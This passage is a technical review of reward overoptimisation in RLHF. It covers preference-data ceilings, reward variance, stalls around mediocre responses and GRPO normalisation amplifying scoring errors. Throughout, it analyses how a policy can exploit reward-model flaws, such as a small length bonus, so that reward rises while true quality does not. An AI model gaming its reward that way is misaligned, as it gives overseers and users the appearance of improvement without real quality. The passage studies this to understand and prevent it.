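*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends a penalty based on Rényi divergence to guard against this problem. Rényi divergence gives more weight than KL divergence does to responses whose probability has grown many times over. In the example with the one-in-a-million response, the KL divergence is 0.006 but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 0.69. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting Rényi divergence limits the reward under a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept reward and gold score in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

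### A ceiling set by preference data

The theory with the most direct bearing on data comes from Aouad and colleagues, who asked in September 2026 how much any policy could gain from a given number of comparisons. Their model contains a large collection of possible responses, each with a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The preference data contains M comparisons, collected without knowing which prompt will come up. The starting policy picks a suitable response without regard to quality, and the trained policy may use the comparisons but must stay within a KL divergence of K. Its average gain in quality can't exceed

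σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof derives two limits on the gain in average quality, and the smaller one applies. One limit comes from the KL divergence. Under the starting policy, the quality of the chosen response is a random draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality from information theory shows that a policy within a KL divergence of K can raise the average of such a draw by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The tightest limit is σ√(2K), reached when t is √(2K)/σ. This is the same square-root relation as before, but here it is a strict upper limit at any distance from the starting policy.

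The other part concerns the comparisons, M of which involve at most 2M different responses. The data contains no information about the rest, so their expected quality stays at the average. About 2pM of the covered responses suit a given prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of these would gain no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

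With σ = 1 and p = 0.001, the limits are:

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain | KL divergence at which the data becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.47 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.26 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 |

Ten times as many comparisons raise the upper limit from 3.26 to 3.90, and the next tenfold increase adds less. Actual gains may fall below these limits. Aouad and colleagues also showed that comparing every pair within a smaller set of responses can approach the limit, but their guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. With p = 0.001, M must be at least eight million comparisons. Noisy labels lower the guaranteed gain but leave the upper limit unchanged.

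The formula includes M, the amount of preference data, but not the number of policy training prompts. Once the policy has reached the ceiling, training it on more prompts can't raise quality, however varied they are. This fits the disappointing results from larger prompt sets. However, the theory leaves prompts out because it assumes that the policy can already make the best use of its reward on every prompt. A real policy may need many prompts to get close to that point.

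The theory predicts that quality levels off at or below the ceiling, but it doesn't explain why the reward keeps rising. In the construction that approaches the limit, each response's reward is its expected quality given the comparisons. Average reward and average quality are then equal for every policy the theory allows, so the two curves would level off together. For the reward to keep rising, the reward model must give high scores that its data doesn't justify, as in the example of overlong answers.

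To test the predicted effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold model and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They collected 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts and varied the number used for training from 600 to all 300,000. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached with each reward model.

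For the 0.6B reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. The peak gain clearly keeps rising with more preference data while each further comparison adds less. The experiment hardly distinguishes the two logarithmic formulas, though, because their curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise over this range. With noisy labels, log M fitted the 0.6B results slightly better. With clean labels and the 1.7B and 4B reward models, the square root of log M fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

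The fits also left the height and slope of the curve free, so they test only its shape, not the size of the gain. Each increase in comparisons came from adding prompts to the preference data, so the benefit may come partly from greater variety. Most importantly, Aouad and colleagues optimised only by best-of-N sampling and reweighting a fixed set of responses. They left policy training and human preferences to future work, so nobody has yet shown that a trained policy's plateau moves with M in this way.

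### When scores are too close together

A policy can also stop improving because its reward differs too little among the responses it is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward or true quality grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of this reward variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time.

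Training on a perfectly accurate reward model can still hardly change the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gives a good response 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 is as accurate as one that gives them 1 and 0. But policy training depends on the size of the difference, and a difference of 0.001 is too small to have much effect.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8B policy with seven rewards on the same scale. One was the gold score itself, and another ranked responses the same way but squeezed the scores closer together. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The squeezed reward did worse than several inaccurate reward models, and early in training some of those worked better than training on the gold score itself. With longer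 training, gold scores levelled off sooner with the learned rewards than with the gold reward, and sometimes fell. A reward that spreads responses widely can therefore speed up early progress but lead to a lower plateau.

Low reward variance slows both reward and quality, so it can't alone explain why reward keeps rising when quality doesn't. It might explain this in a run on mixed subjects, if rewards varied widely among chat responses but were nearly equal among maths solutions. Measuring reward variance separately for each subject would test this explanation.

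Training can also stall around mediocre responses when the reward is correct. In a simplified model with one prompt and no overlap between responses, the score that determines a response's probability (its logit) grows at a rate equal to that probability times the response's advantage, which is its quality minus the average. Suppose a poor response has quality 0 and probability 69%, a mediocre one has quality 0.5 and probability 30%, and an excellent one has quality 1 and probability 1%. The average quality is 0.16, so the mediocre response's logit grows at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, about twelve times as fast as the excellent one's, which grows at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008.

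*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a stall can last arbitrarily long. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score would help the policy reach the excellent one sooner. Other errors, such as those on responses the policy almost never writes, are harmless, at least over a limited period of training. The paper used these distinctions to build accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. These measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was still sometimes weak. Like low variance, such a stall holds back reward as well as quality.

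### When normalisation enlarges small errors

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, counteracts low reward variance, but it may also magnify scoring errors once a policy's responses have become alike. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument by modeling each score as true quality plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Early in training, true quality within a group might have a standard deviation of 0.5, so noise makes up 4% of the variance in the scores. If responses later become so similar that their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, noise makes up 80%.

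Normalisation gives both groups the same total influence on the update. After it, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.20 in the early group and 0.89 in the late group, so noise has more than four times as much effect in the late group. Without the division, the late scores would be just as unreliable, but they would change the policy much less.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, normalisation preserves only the sign of the difference between their scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. Checkable answers offer some protection, because responses that are all correct get the same score and, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes, give no useful signal. A learned reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score, so normalisation nearly always has some difference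 to enlarge. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) cites earlier reports of such "illusory advantages" in image generation and proves a version of the effect for agents whose attempts at a task all fail.

As the theory predicts, removing the division seems to help more with learned rewards than with rewards of 0 or 1. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, it raised an 8B policy's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 and its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. It made little difference on maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1, where the scores contain no such noise.

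The comparison covers finished policies, so it's an inference that the harm grows as responses become more alike, and so is the link to a rising reward. Random noise wouldn't make the reward climb, but a small, consistent error could. Suppose a reward model gave slightly longer answers an extra 0.02 points. The bonus would have little effect while quality varied widely within a group. Once quality was nearly equal, normalisation could make the bonus the main thing the policy learns, and the reward would rise without quality improving.

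Hou and colleagues used normalised rewards with both algorithms, so this effect could have harmed their policies. One way to test this would be to repeat one of their runs without the division and record how much the scores in each group differed. Reward and quality can also separate without normalisation, since Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall behind the reward in best-of-N sampling, which doesn't update the policy.
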